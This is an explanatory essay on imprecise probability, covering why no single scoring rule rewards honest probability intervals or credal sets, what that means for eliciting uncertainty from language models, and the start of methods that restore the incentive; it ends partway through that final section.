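# Eliciting and scoring interval and credal forecasts from language models

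## Intervals, sets of probabilities and scoring rules

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to an event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Large language models normally give a single probability, but they can also give a range, such as "between 20% and 50%", or a set of probability distributions. Statisticians and philosophers studied ranges and sets like these, under the name "imprecise probability", long before language models existed. A range can show how little the evidence settles, but it is difficult to judge how good the range was once the outcome is known.

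### Two forecasters who both say 50%

Suppose one forecaster has watched a coin land a hundred times, with heads in about half the tosses, and gives heads a 50% chance on the next toss. Another forecaster has a coin that could have any bias, and also gives heads a 50% chance because nothing they know favours heads over tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses a similar pair of cases to separate the balance of the evidence (which way it leans) from its weight (how much of it there is). The balance is the same for both coins, but there is much more evidence about the first, and the 50% forecasts don't show this difference.

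Both people have given a *precise forecast*, meaning a single probability for an event or a single distribution over outcomes. A *probability interval* consists of a lower and an upper probability for one event. With intervals, the forecaster with the hundred tosses can stay at 0.5, while the other can report [0, 1], the *vacuous interval*, which gives a reader no information about the event.

Having no idea how likely heads is differs from judging it 50% likely, and a small change in a bet can show the difference. Suppose one ticket pays $1 on heads and another pays $1 on tails. For the well-tested coin, the tickets are equally good, so raising the heads payout to $1.01 makes that ticket better. For the unknown coin, the extra cent doesn't settle which ticket is better, because the heads ticket is still worse if the chance of heads is 30% and still better if it is 60%.

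*The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield, 2017) nevertheless sets out an argument for 50%, using a coin whose chance of heads is known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.95. Nothing favors one chance in that range over another, so one spreads belief evenly over the range and takes the average, 0.5. The philosopher James M. Joyce, whose position Schoenfield later argues against, rejects the averaging. In his view, a person who settles on 0.5 acts as though they had evidence against every other chance, when they have none.

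### From intervals to credal sets

Most evidence falls between a hundred tosses and nothing. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, imagine someone who glimpses an urn being filled and knows that three of its ten balls are red, but not the colours of the other seven. The chance of drawing red is 0.3 if none of the other seven are red and 1 if all of them are, so these are the lower and upper probabilities of red. For "not red" they are 0 and 0.7.

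The upper probability of an event is always one minus the lower probability of the opposite event, so a forecaster who gives lower probabilities for both has given the whole interval. The width of the interval is one minus the sum of those two lower probabilities, here 1 − (0.3 + 0) = 0.7. It is a rough measure of how much the evidence leaves open, and for a precise forecaster it is zero, whatever the subject. The measure is only rough because conflicting evidence can also widen the interval. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about whether a coin favours heads or tails, a forecaster may have plenty of evidence and still give a wide interval.

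The interval summarizes a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that a forecaster treats as candidates without choosing among them. The lower probability of an event is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. The set can contain information that these two numbers leave out. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler describe a coin lying across the street from a trick-coin factory that makes exactly two kinds of coin, one that lands heads a quarter of the time and one that lands heads three quarters of the time. The fitting belief about the coin's chance of heads is the pair {1/4, 3/4}. The interval [1/4, 3/4] would also include a chance of 1/2, which neither kind of coin has.

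A forecaster who also gives each kind of coin a probability of ½ would put the chance of heads at ½ × ¼ + ½ × ¾ = ½, which is another way to arrive at "50%". This average merges *first-order uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which outcome is true, with *second-order uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which probabilities are right. A credal set keeps them separate. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) explains that each distribution in the set expresses first-order uncertainty and the set itself expresses second-order uncertainty.

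Defenders of precise probability can reasonably answer that the difference shows up in how much each forecast changes with new evidence. If the factory coin lands heads once, the heads-favouring kind becomes three times as likely as the other, and the forecast for the next toss should rise from 0.5 to 0.625. A forecaster whose 50% is based on a hundred tosses will barely change it. But one has to ask further questions to see this difference, such as what the forecast would be after one head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the greater stability of the second forecast still gives no reason to prefer a bet on the well-tested coin.

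*Verbalised uncertainty* is the uncertainty a language model states in its answer when asked. Researchers can also compute uncertainty from a model's outputs or internals without asking the model to state it. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) computes it using several small trained add-ons to one fixed model. Each add-on yields a distribution over candidate answers, and together these distributions span a credal set, which gives a lower and an upper probability for every answer.

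### Ranges for probabilities and ranges for quantities

"The chance of rain tomorrow is between 60% and 80%" is a *probability interval*. "New Zealand has between 4.8 and 5.6 million people, with 90% confidence" is a *quantity interval*, a range meant to contain an unknown number with a stated probability. The two look alike and people confuse them, but they need quite different checks.

A 90% range for New Zealand's population either contains the true value or doesn't. Given a few hundred such ranges, one can compute their *coverage*, the share that contain the true value, which should be about 90% if the ranges are well judged. This check doesn't work for a range of probabilities, such as a 0.6 to 0.8 chance of rain tomorrow, because the outcome is either 1 (rain) or 0 (no rain), and neither number lies in the range.

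A forecaster with precise probabilities can still give a wide quantity interval. For example, someone with one exact distribution over New Zealand's population can report the range between its 5th and 95th percentiles. Because the range comes from a single distribution, an ordinary score, the interval score, can reward reporting it honestly. A range written in percentages may be a quantity interval or a range of probabilities. A forecast that election turnout will be 60% to 70% is a quantity interval, because the count will determine the actual turnout.

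### Scoring a single probability

Bets can be used to elicit a person's probabilities, but the person may bet strategically. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) give the example of a bookmaker who thinks an event has a probability of 0.50 and must post one price for both buying and selling. If the bookmaker expects the customer to assign the event a probability of 0.75, the bookmaker can profit by posting a price of 0.70, which hides the bookmaker's true opinion. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti removed the customer and replaced the bet with a penalty.

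The penalty comes from a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a forecast and the outcome into a number. Here that number is a loss, so lower is better. De Finetti used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The two forecasters at the start give the same answer, so they also get the same score.

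Now take a forecaster who believes that an event has a probability of 0.7 and is deciding what to report. The expected losses, by the forecaster's own lights, are:

- report 0.7: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21
- report 0.6: 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.112 + 0.108 = 0.22
- report 0.9: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *r*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)², where lower is better. The first term reflects the uncertainty of the event, and the forecaster cannot change it. The second penalizes misreporting and is zero only when *r* equals *p*. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting their true belief. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the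 forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

Plausible formulas can fail the test. If the loss were the distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, a forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports *r* would expect to lose 0.7 − 0.4*r*, which falls as *r* rises. The expected loss is 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a report of 1. Any forecaster whose belief is above 0.5 would likewise minimize expected loss by reporting 1.

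The word "only" in the definition matters too because, as Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler point out, if another report tied with the honest one, a forecaster could give that instead without penalty. The argument also assumes that the forecaster is trying to minimize expected loss. A person can want to do this for money or reputation, but for a language model the assumption is reasonable only to the extent that its training rewarded low losses.

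### Choosing with a credal set

With a precise forecast, one can rank all the available options by their expected results. A credal set often gives only a partial ranking, because it places one option above another only if that option has the better expected result under every distribution in the set.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, works through an example with a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. Four of the available options are enough to show the problem, and the table gives them informal names.

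| Option | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected payoff if heads has chance 0.28 | Expected payoff if heads has chance 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back heads | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| Back tails | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| Hedge | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| Sure sum | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Backing tails is best if the chance of heads is below 2/5, the hedge is best between 2/5 and 2/3, and backing heads is best above 2/3. The credal set overlaps all three regions, so choosing among the options requires a rule in addition to the set.

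*Γ-maximin* (read "gamma-maximin") picks the option whose worst expected result over the credal set is best. The worst expected results in the table are 1.12, 1.20, 2.28 and 2.35, so it picks the sure sum, at 2.35. Troffaes likens the rule to playing against an opponent who chooses the distribution. If the credal set is vacuous, the opponent can choose any outcome, and the rule reduces to comparing the lowest payoffs.

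An option is *E-admissible* if it is best according to at least one distribution in the credal set. Here, backing heads, backing tails and the hedge are all E-admissible. The sure sum is the only option in the table that is not, because it is not the best option at any chance of heads. Γ-maximin selects the sure sum, so the two criteria have no option in common on this bet. E-admissibility also provides no way to choose among the three options it allows.

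The criteria also differ when the coin from the trick-coin factory replaces Troffaes's. Γ-maximin gives the same answer for the pair {1/4, 3/4} as for the interval [1/4, 3/4], because an expected payoff changes linearly with the chance of heads and so is lowest at an end of the range. E-admissibility permits the hedge for the interval but not for the pair, because the hedge is best only for chances between 2/5 and 2/3, and the pair contains none of these. Singh and colleagues treat two credal sets as equivalent when filling in the gaps makes them identical. This makes no difference to someone using Γ-maximin, but it can discard information that matters under E-admissibility.

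### Precise or imprecise?

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues for precise probabilities by considering how someone should bet if their probability for an event is the interval [10%, 80%]. This person is offered two bets, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it does not. Bet B wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it does not, so taking both bets gains $5 for certain. Someone with a precise probability always takes at least one bet, because A has a positive expected value below 60% and B has one above 40%. With the interval, each bet's expected value could be positive or negative, so refusing either one seems permissible, and the person may refuse both and miss the certain $5.

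Elga objects that telling the person to bet by the midpoint of the interval defeats the purpose of using an interval. If the midpoint is 45%, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens is worth exactly $45. But if the evidence is too thin to fix the probability at 45%, it is odd that the same evidence should fix the ticket's price.

Elga later withdrew part of the argument, accepting in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that Γ-maximin escapes it if the person plans ahead. A person who has accepted A will also accept B, since that turns a possible loss into a sure $5, while a person who has refused A will refuse B and end with nothing. Anyone who foresees this accepts A. However, Γ-maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. More permissive rules still allow the double refusal, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,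 some of their defenders find nothing wrong in that. Elga's remaining argument is an objection to particular decision rules, which is a much weaker claim than that subjective probabilities should be sharp.

The case for imprecise probabilities is that belief should be no more specific than the evidence. Elga, who argues against this view, gives the best illustration of it. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There is no reason to choose 54% over 18% or 91% as the probability that the next object is toothpaste, and no symmetry to appeal to as there is with a coin.

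People's choices also sometimes fit a set of probabilities better than a single distribution. Daniel Ellsberg's urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many experimental subjects would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution supports both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. Γ-maximin supports both. The worst-case chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and it is 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". Some later experiments found the pattern to be less common than its fame suggests, and even where people do choose this way, their choices may not be rational.

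The interval [0, 1] is a poor starting point for a forecaster who wants to learn from evidence. A forecaster who starts there and updates every distribution in the set will usually still be at [0, 1] afterwards, because the set includes distributions so close to 0 or 1 that no ordinary evidence shifts them much. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as the natural result of starting with no opinion, and noted that nearly vacuous starting points can still lead to reasonable conclusions.

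The other great advantage of precise forecasts is that they have strictly proper scores. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no score consisting of a single real number is strictly proper for probability intervals. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think defenders of imprecise belief can accept this result, because their case never rested on accuracy. They compare a historian who knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops with someone who believes that every nineteenth-century president did. The two are equally accurate about Arthur, but only the historian has good evidence. This seems right as a defence of imprecise belief. It is less help to someone who receives the answer "between 20% and 50%" and wants to know whether the forecaster had any incentive to report that range honestly.

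## Why no single score rewards honest probability intervals

Seidenfeld and colleagues proved, in Proposition 5 of their 2011 paper, that no continuous single-number score is strictly proper for probability intervals. A score is continuous if a small change in the report makes only a small change in the loss. A journal version of the paper followed in 2012.

A forecaster whose belief is an interval has no single expected loss to minimize, so "strictly proper" only makes sense together with a decision rule. Seidenfeld and colleagues place two conditions on the rule. It must agree with minimizing expected loss when the interval shrinks to a point. It must also respect admissibility, a weak principle that lets a forecaster choosing between reports A and B pick A if A never has a higher loss than B. Γ-maximin meets both conditions, and so do many less cautious rules.

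### A proof for one event

One can plot any report about a single event as a point, with the loss if the event happens on the horizontal axis and the loss if it does not on the vertical axis. Points nearer the bottom left are better. Under the Brier score, a precise forecast *r* sits at ((1 − *r*)², *r*²), which puts a forecast of 0 at (1, 0), a forecast of 0.5 at (0.25, 0.25) and a forecast of 1 at (0, 1). As *r* rises, the point moves left and up, so the precise forecasts trace a falling curve. Other strictly proper scores give curves of different shapes, but they all fall, because if a higher forecast had no greater loss than a lower one in either outcome, nobody would have a reason to give the lower one.

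Now suppose that some continuous score is strictly proper for intervals. A precise forecast is an interval of zero width, so the score must also be strictly proper for precise forecasts, and their points trace a falling curve. We can plot the point for any wider interval and find the precise forecast *r* that has the same loss as the interval if the event happens. We then compare the losses of *r* and the interval if the event does not happen.

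- If the interval's point is on or above the curve, the precise forecast *r* matches or beats the interval whatever happens. By admissibility, someone who holds the interval may report *r* instead, so honesty is not the only best report.
- If the interval's point is below the curve, the interval does as well as *r* if the event happens and better if it does not. Someone whose precise belief is *r* then expects a lower loss from reporting the interval, so the precise forecaster stops being honest.

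Either way, the score is not strictly proper. A few edge cases need a separate check. If *r* is exactly 1, the precise forecaster is certain of the event and expects the same loss from both reports, which is enough to violate strict properness. If the interval's loss when the event happens is higher than that of every precise forecast, the same comparison works with a forecast of 0. If it is lower than that of every precise forecast, a forecaster who is certain of the event will prefer the interval.

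Schoenfield uses the same matching step in a related proof, while Seidenfeld and colleagues work from a general formula for proper scores.

The choice of *r* in the proof relies on continuity. If the losses of precise forecasts jumped from 0.3 to 0.2, no precise forecast would match an interval with a loss of 0.25, and the proof's two cases might not cover that interval. A score with a few well-placed jumps therefore seems able to avoid the proof's conclusion.

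Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler close this gap with a different argument. Suppose two intervals have the same loss if the event happens, and the first has a lower loss if it does not. The first is then never worse than the second, so a forecaster who holds the second may report the first instead. A strictly proper score must therefore give every interval a different loss for the case where the event happens. But an interval is specified by two numbers, and a continuous function that maps a two-dimensional set of intervals to single numbers must give some of them the same value. The score would have to jump somewhere within every region of intervals, however small. One might defend a jump at a few special places, such as the step from an interval to a precise probability, but it is hard to justify jumps everywhere.

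Their version of the theorem also allows infinite losses, so giving the vacuous interval an infinite penalty does not help. It covers any finite number of propositions and some other formats for uncertain belief, including Dempster–Shafer functions, which assign belief to sets of outcomes as well as single ones. Changing the format of the report is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

### Four scores that fail

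The table applies four scoring rules to three reports. Each report is centred on 0.5, so its loss under any one of these rules is the same whether or not the event happens.

| Scoring rule | Precise 0.5 | [0.25, 0.75] | [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better end only | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Better end plus width | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 1 |
| Both ends added | 1.5 | 1.625 | 2 |
| Midpoint | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

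Seidenfeld and colleagues start from the "better end" rule, which applies the Brier score to whichever end of the interval turns out closer to the truth. For an interval [*p*, *q*], the loss is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not. Widening an interval never increases the loss, and only the vacuous interval [0, 1] guarantees a loss of zero, so every forecaster should report it. Betting has a similar weakness. A bookmaker who posts separate buying and selling prices can overstate their uncertainty, widening the gap between the prices so that they accept only strictly favourable bets.

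The "better end" rule can still expose inconsistent forecasts if each set of forecasts is compared only with others that are at least as precise. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and a forecaster gives each of them the interval [0.55, 0.80]. The lower ends add up to 1.65, but the three probabilities must add up to 1. The total loss is 0.645 whoever wins, compared with 0.375 for giving each candidate [0.25, 0.50], an interval of the same width. This comparison cannot show whether a coherent interval is the one the forecaster believes.

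Penalizing width, the obvious fix, can still reward a dishonest report. Seidenfeld and colleagues add the interval's width to the loss, so [0.25, 0.75] has a loss of 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16, while a precise forecast of 0.5 has a loss of only 1/4. The interval has the higher loss whatever the outcome, so someone who sincerely holds it should report 0.5 instead.

A full unit of loss per unit of width may be too harsh a penalty, so suppose the penalty is *c* times the width. The interval [0.25, 0.75] then has a loss of 1/16 + *c*/2, which equals the precise forecast's loss of 1/4 when *c* is 3/8. The interval has a higher loss than the precise forecast if *c* is above 3/8 and a lower loss if *c* is below it, in which case someone who believes exactly 0.5 should report the interval. Setting *c* to 3/8 produces a tie for this interval but not for others. At that value, [0.4, 0.6] has a loss of 0.235,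 which is lower than the precise forecast's, while [0.1, 0.9] has a higher loss of 0.31.

The "both ends added" rule comes from the second example that Seidenfeld and colleagues give. They construct one score for the lower end of the interval and another for the upper end. Each of these works well for its own end under Γ-maximin. Added together, they amount to the Brier score of the lower end, plus the Brier score of the upper end, plus 1. The vacuous interval has a loss of 2 and a precise 0.5 has a loss of 1.5, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the event should claim to think it exactly 50% likely. More generally, any interval loses to its own midpoint by half the square of its width, whatever happens. (Keeping the two scores separate and ranking one above the other avoids this.)

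If only the midpoint is scored, an interval gets the same loss as a point forecast at its midpoint. The loss is 0.25 for [0, 1], [0.25, 0.75] and the point forecast 0.5, so the forecaster can choose any width without penalty.

### A stronger demand and a constant score

Singh and colleagues set a stricter requirement than the 2011 theorem does. They call a score proper only if the honest report has the best expected score under every distribution in the forecaster's credal set. By their Theorem 4.2, no score is strictly proper in this sense, and a score can be proper only if it is constant, meaning that every report gets the same score for a given outcome.

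The credal set of a forecaster with the vacuous interval [0, 1] includes a distribution that gives the event probability 1. According to that distribution, reporting 1 has an expected Brier loss of 0, so for honesty to be optimal, the vacuous report must also have a loss of 0 if the event happens. The set also includes a distribution that gives the event probability 0, so the vacuous report must have a loss of 0 if the event does not happen. But then a forecaster who believes 0.5, and expects to lose 0.25 by saying so, will report [0, 1] instead. The only scores that avoid this problem give no precise forecast an advantage over any other.

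The general argument is just as short. Compare the vacuous report with a precise forecast *r* strictly between 0 and 1. The vacuous forecaster's credal set includes certainty in each direction, so the vacuous report must do at least as well as *r* if the event happens, and at least as well if it does not. But someone who believes *r* must not expect to gain by switching to the vacuous report. Both requirements hold only if the two reports have identical losses in both outcomes. Every interval must match the vacuous report for the same reason. (Strictly, the argument leaves room for an extra penalty on a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 that turns out wrong, which does nothing to reward honest intervals.)

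This result doesn't need continuity, and it rules out every useful score, not only the strictly proper ones, but it requires much more of a score. A Γ-maximin forecaster considers only the worst expected loss, so an honest report can be that forecaster's best choice even when another report is better under some distribution in the set. Suppose a forecaster with the interval [0.2, 0.6] faces the score for the lower end alone. The honest report, 0.2, is best under Γ-maximin, but 0.6 is best under the distribution that gives the event a 60% chance. This disagreement is enough to disqualify the score under the definition that Singh and colleagues use.

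A defender of intervals can reasonably reject the demand that all the distributions in a credal set agree on which report to make, since the set is meant to represent disagreement. Singh and colleagues similarly trace the impossibility to the forecaster's indecision, and propose that the forecast's user say in advance how to settle such disagreements. The 2011 theorem is harder to dismiss because it allows the forecaster to settle them by almost any sensible rule.

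### What to give up

The theorem is a particular problem for philosophers who judge beliefs by their accuracy, or closeness to the truth. Joyce holds that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy, and also that thin evidence calls for imprecise beliefs. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that these views are inconsistent when combined with several assumptions that seem harmless on their own. The two assumptions that matter most for the replies are that a single number can measure a belief's inaccuracy, and "strict immodesty", the principle that a rational person, considering accuracy alone, finds only their own belief state rational. Strict immodesty corresponds to strict properness, but concerns belief rather than reporting.

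Joyce said in conversation with Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler that a single number can measure a belief's inaccuracy only when the belief is precise. One natural way to develop this idea is to assign the interval [1/3, 2/3] a range of inaccuracy. If the event happens, the Brier loss ranges from 1/9 (for 2/3) to 4/9 (for 1/3).

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that this concession applies to precise beliefs too. Suppose Jim strongly believes that it rains often in Seattle and that Munich is in northern Germany. Both beliefs are precise, but only the first is accurate. They argue that combining the two into an overall score depends on how much Jim cares about climate and geography, so precise beliefs have no purely factual overall score either. If that is a reason not to score intervals with single numbers, it is also a reason not to score precise beliefs about several things that way, and many of the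 arguments that Joyce and others base on accuracy would fail. Joyce's reply also creates a practical problem, because a developer who trains a model with an ordinary reward needs a single number, not a range from 1/9 to 4/9.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler replace strict immodesty with "mild immodesty", which says that a rational person finds their own belief rational but may find others rational too. Joyce defends strict immodesty by arguing that a belief undermines itself if it implies that some other belief would be more accurate. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out a belief that implies another would be equally accurate. Strict immodesty is also very demanding in ordinary cases. If Jules thinks rain is 90% likely and Jim thinks it is 90.1% likely, each must regard the other as irrational.

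The weaker principle is consistent with the other assumptions, but scores that satisfy it do little to encourage interval reports. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler add some plausible conditions, such as that adding possibilities farther from the truth never makes a belief more accurate. They prove that any score meeting these conditions must give each interval exactly the loss of some precise probability within it. On the graph, every interval lies on the curve. Midpoint scoring is one example, and they call it "useless from an experimenter's perspective" because it gives nobody a reason to report [0, 1] rather than 0.5. They accept this because their case for imprecise belief does not rest on accuracy.

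By contrast, according to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, the philosophers Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb have said in conversation that the theorem is a further reason to reject imprecise beliefs. That inference depends on the premise that accuracy is all that matters in a belief. Without that premise, the theorem shows only that a certain kind of score for imprecise beliefs does not exist, which is not enough to reject the beliefs themselves.

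Schoenfield argues that *if* accuracy is the source of all rational requirements, then rationality never requires imprecise beliefs. Her argument relies on a principle she calls Permission: rationality cannot require your belief state if another is at least as accurate whatever happens, on every acceptable measure of accuracy. The matching argument shows that, with numerical scores, every interval has a precise probability that is exactly as accurate in both outcomes, provided that no coherent belief is less accurate than another belief in both.

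Her second argument is aimed at people who, like Joyce, refuse to measure accuracy with numbers. It compares two beliefs about her coin, whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.05 and 0.95. One belief assigns the interval [0.05, 0.95] to both heads and tails, and the other assigns 0.5 to both. Whichever way the coin lands, the imprecise belief has assigned the same interval to a truth and a falsehood, so its accuracy is the same for heads as for tails, whatever kind of object measures accuracy. The same is true of the 0.5 belief. If either belief were more accurate than the other when the coin landed heads, it would also be more accurate when the coin landed tails, so it would be certain to be more accurate. Schoenfield rules this out for coherent beliefs, so neither is ever more accurate than the other.

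If [0.05, 0.95] is never less accurate than 0.5, then Permission implies that rationality cannot require a belief of 0.5 even about a coin known to be fair, though almost everyone thinks it does. Schoenfield concludes that someone who explains rationality entirely by accuracy should deny that imprecise beliefs are permissible in such cases. That person then has no reason to protect imprecise beliefs from losing for certain, and the problem with the fair coin goes away.

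The argument about non-numerical scores seems weaker than the one about numerical scores. When accuracy is a range or some other object, two beliefs may not be comparable, so they may not be equally accurate even if neither is more accurate. It is less clear that people are free to give up their own belief when an alternative is incomparable with it than when the alternative is equally accurate.

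Some later work questions the framework rather than the proofs. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* points out that several accuracy measures for imprecise beliefs can be combined with several decision rules, and that only some combinations favour imprecision. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield object that the standard approaches seem to let a person switch back and forth between a precise and an imprecise belief without new evidence if the two tie on accuracy. On their alternative account, which is based on how a person should make educated guesses, it is always irrational to move arbitrarily from a precise belief to an imprecise one, but it can be rational to move the other way. This provides some basis in accuracy for distinguishing 0.5 from [0, 1], but it does so by changing the framework and does not produce a single score that rewards honest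 intervals.

### Training a model to report its own uncertainty

Machine learning researchers ran into a similar obstacle when they sought to train models to output a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over probabilities. For a coin, it might put most of its weight on chances of heads near 0.5 and a little on chances as low as 0.3. Unlike a credal set, a second-order distribution assigns weights to the candidate probabilities, but it is also meant to separate well-supported forecasts from guesses. The natural plan was to choose a suitable loss and train the model on observed outcomes.

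*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examines the losses that several published methods use. The simplest takes an ordinary loss, such as the Brier score, and averages it over the probabilities in the reported distribution. For a single event, this average equals the Brier score of the distribution's mean plus the distribution's variance, so the variance term penalises a model just for reporting uncertainty. A model that puts half its weight on 0.25 and half on 0.75 has a loss of 0.3125, while a model that puts all its weight on 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. This is the "both ends added" problem again, with the extra 1 removed and the total halved.

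Their first theorem follows from this. With the averaged Brier or logarithmic loss, the report that minimizes the loss always puts all its weight on a single probability, however small the sample. The trained model reports complete certainty that the chance of heads is exactly one half, whether it has seen one head in two tosses or five thousand heads in ten thousand.

The published methods usually add a penalty, scaled by a setting λ, for departing from a uniform distribution over all probabilities. Bengs and colleagues prove that if λ is too small, the model still reports complete certainty, and if λ is too large, the model does not settle on the true probability even with unlimited data. The two theorems leave open whether a value in between could avoid both problems, so the researchers also ran simulations. The table shows some of their results for a fair coin, averaged over ten runs.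 The numbers measure how spread out the best report is, from 0 for complete certainty to 9.967 for a uniform distribution.

| Penalty setting λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.382 | 4.869 | 1.575 |
| 1 | 9.615 | 6.430 | 3.215 |
| 10 | 9.958 | 8.190 | 4.870 |

For the positive values of λ shown, the reported uncertainty falls as data accumulate, but its level depends heavily on λ. A spread of about 4.87 corresponds to 1,000 tosses when λ is 0.1 and to 100,000 tosses when λ is 10. A reader who does not know λ therefore cannot tell from the report how much evidence there was, and the data do not determine the right value of λ.

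A large enough penalty also makes a wide distribution the best report for a model that has learned a fair coin's chance perfectly. A spread-out report centred on 0.5 has nearly the same average loss as one concentrated there, so the penalty outweighs the small gain from concentrating the report. Bengs and colleagues suggest reading such a report as knowledge that the prediction makes little difference, which is different from ignorance about the coin.

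Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, then asked whether any loss could work. Their theorems exclude losses under certain conditions. They acknowledge that these conditions don't cover every case, and conclude that there seems to be no suitable loss. One theorem is too strong as stated, because it is meant to exclude even losses under which honesty ties for best. The Brier score applied to the mean of the reported distribution is a counterexample. For a yes-or-no event, this loss meets the theorem's condition, and honesty ties for best under it.

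No loss is *strictly* proper for second-order distributions. This result needs no special conditions and follows from how Bengs and colleagues define expected loss. They average the loss over a probability drawn from the forecaster's second-order distribution and an outcome drawn from that probability, so only the average probability of each outcome affects the result. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair, and another has the coin from the trick-coin factory and thinks each kind equally likely. Both put the average chance of heads at ½, so if a report has loss *a* on heads and *b* on tails, both expect to lose ½*a* + ½*b*. This holds for every report, so no loss function can give them different best reports.

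Bengs and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the forecast, which is about probabilities, and the feedback, which consists of outcomes. Scoring the forecast directly would require observing probabilities, which is impossible. Having several outcomes from the same source helps. The person who is sure the coin is fair gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4, while the other gives it 5/16, so an ordinary score for precise forecasts of *pairs* of tosses can distinguish them. This method doesn't work for one-off events such as elections, which have only one outcome.

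### What this implies for language models

Seidenfeld and colleagues studied idealized forecasters and Bengs and colleagues simulated coins, so applying their results to language models is an inference, though a fairly direct one, because training on outcomes reduces the average loss over many questions. Suppose the event happens half the time in each of two groups of questions, one about well-studied processes and the other about obscure matters on which the model has almost no information. Any given report has the same average loss in both groups. Training on the outcome of each question separately therefore does not reward the model for reporting a narrow interval for the first group and a wide one for the second.

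Such training can nevertheless produce intervals that look sensible. Suppose a developer uses the "better end" loss and adds a penalty of 0.2 times the width. On questions where the event happens half the time, and the model cannot tell on which of them it is more likely, the report with the lowest average loss is [0.2, 0.8]. With a multiplier of 0.4 it is [0.4, 0.6], and with 0.5 or more it is the single number 0.5. On questions where the event happens 90% of the time, a multiplier of 0.2 makes the single number 0.9 the best report. The width depends only on the multiplier and on how often the event happens, but a user might take the wide interval as a sign of thin evidence and the single number as a sign of good evidence.

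A model may still give informative intervals for other reasons. It may have learned from human writing to give wide ranges when it knows little, or a developer may train it on intervals that experts consider appropriate. Training on outcomes with a single score won't reinforce either habit. A midpoint score would leave the widths unchanged, and a score that favours precise or vacuous reports would tend to weaken both habits.

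## Methods that restore the incentive to report an honest interval

The impossibility theorem applies when a forecaster reports one interval and receives one score from a formula fixed in advance. Several groups of researchers have changed these conditions so that an honest interval is the best report, or at least a reasonable one. To compare their methods, we apply each to the same forecaster, who believes that an event has a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and has no opinion about where in that range it lies.

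### Two scores in strict order

Seidenfeld and colleagues followed their impossibility theorem with a method that gives up the single number. It uses the two scores behind the "both ends added" rule, one for each end of the interval, without adding them. For a report of [*x*, *y*], the losses are:

| Score | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-Brier | (1 − *x*)² | 1 + *x*² |
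| Upper-Brier | 1 + (1 − *y*)² | *y*² |

The extra 1 in each row determines which distribution is the worst case for a Γ-maximin forecaster. No report can change this 1, so a forecaster with a precise probability would ignore it. Under the lower-Brier score, the loss is at most 1 if the event happens and at least 1 if it does not, so the worst distribution in the credal set is always the one that makes the event least likely. Under the upper-Brier score, it is always the one that makes the event most likely.

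If the event has probability *p*, a reported lower end *x* has an expected lower-Brier score of 1 + *x*² − 2*px*. For the forecaster whose interval is [0.6, 0.8], this score is highest at *p* = 0.6, where a lower end of 0.6 gives 0.64 and a lower end of 0.5 or 0.7 gives 0.65. A reported upper end *y* has an expected upper-Brier score of *y*² + 2*p*(1 − *y*). This score is highest at *p* = 0.8, where an upper end of 0.8 gives 0.96 and an upper end of 0.7 or 0.9 gives 0.97. The best report is therefore [0.6, 0.8], because each end minimizes its highest expected score.

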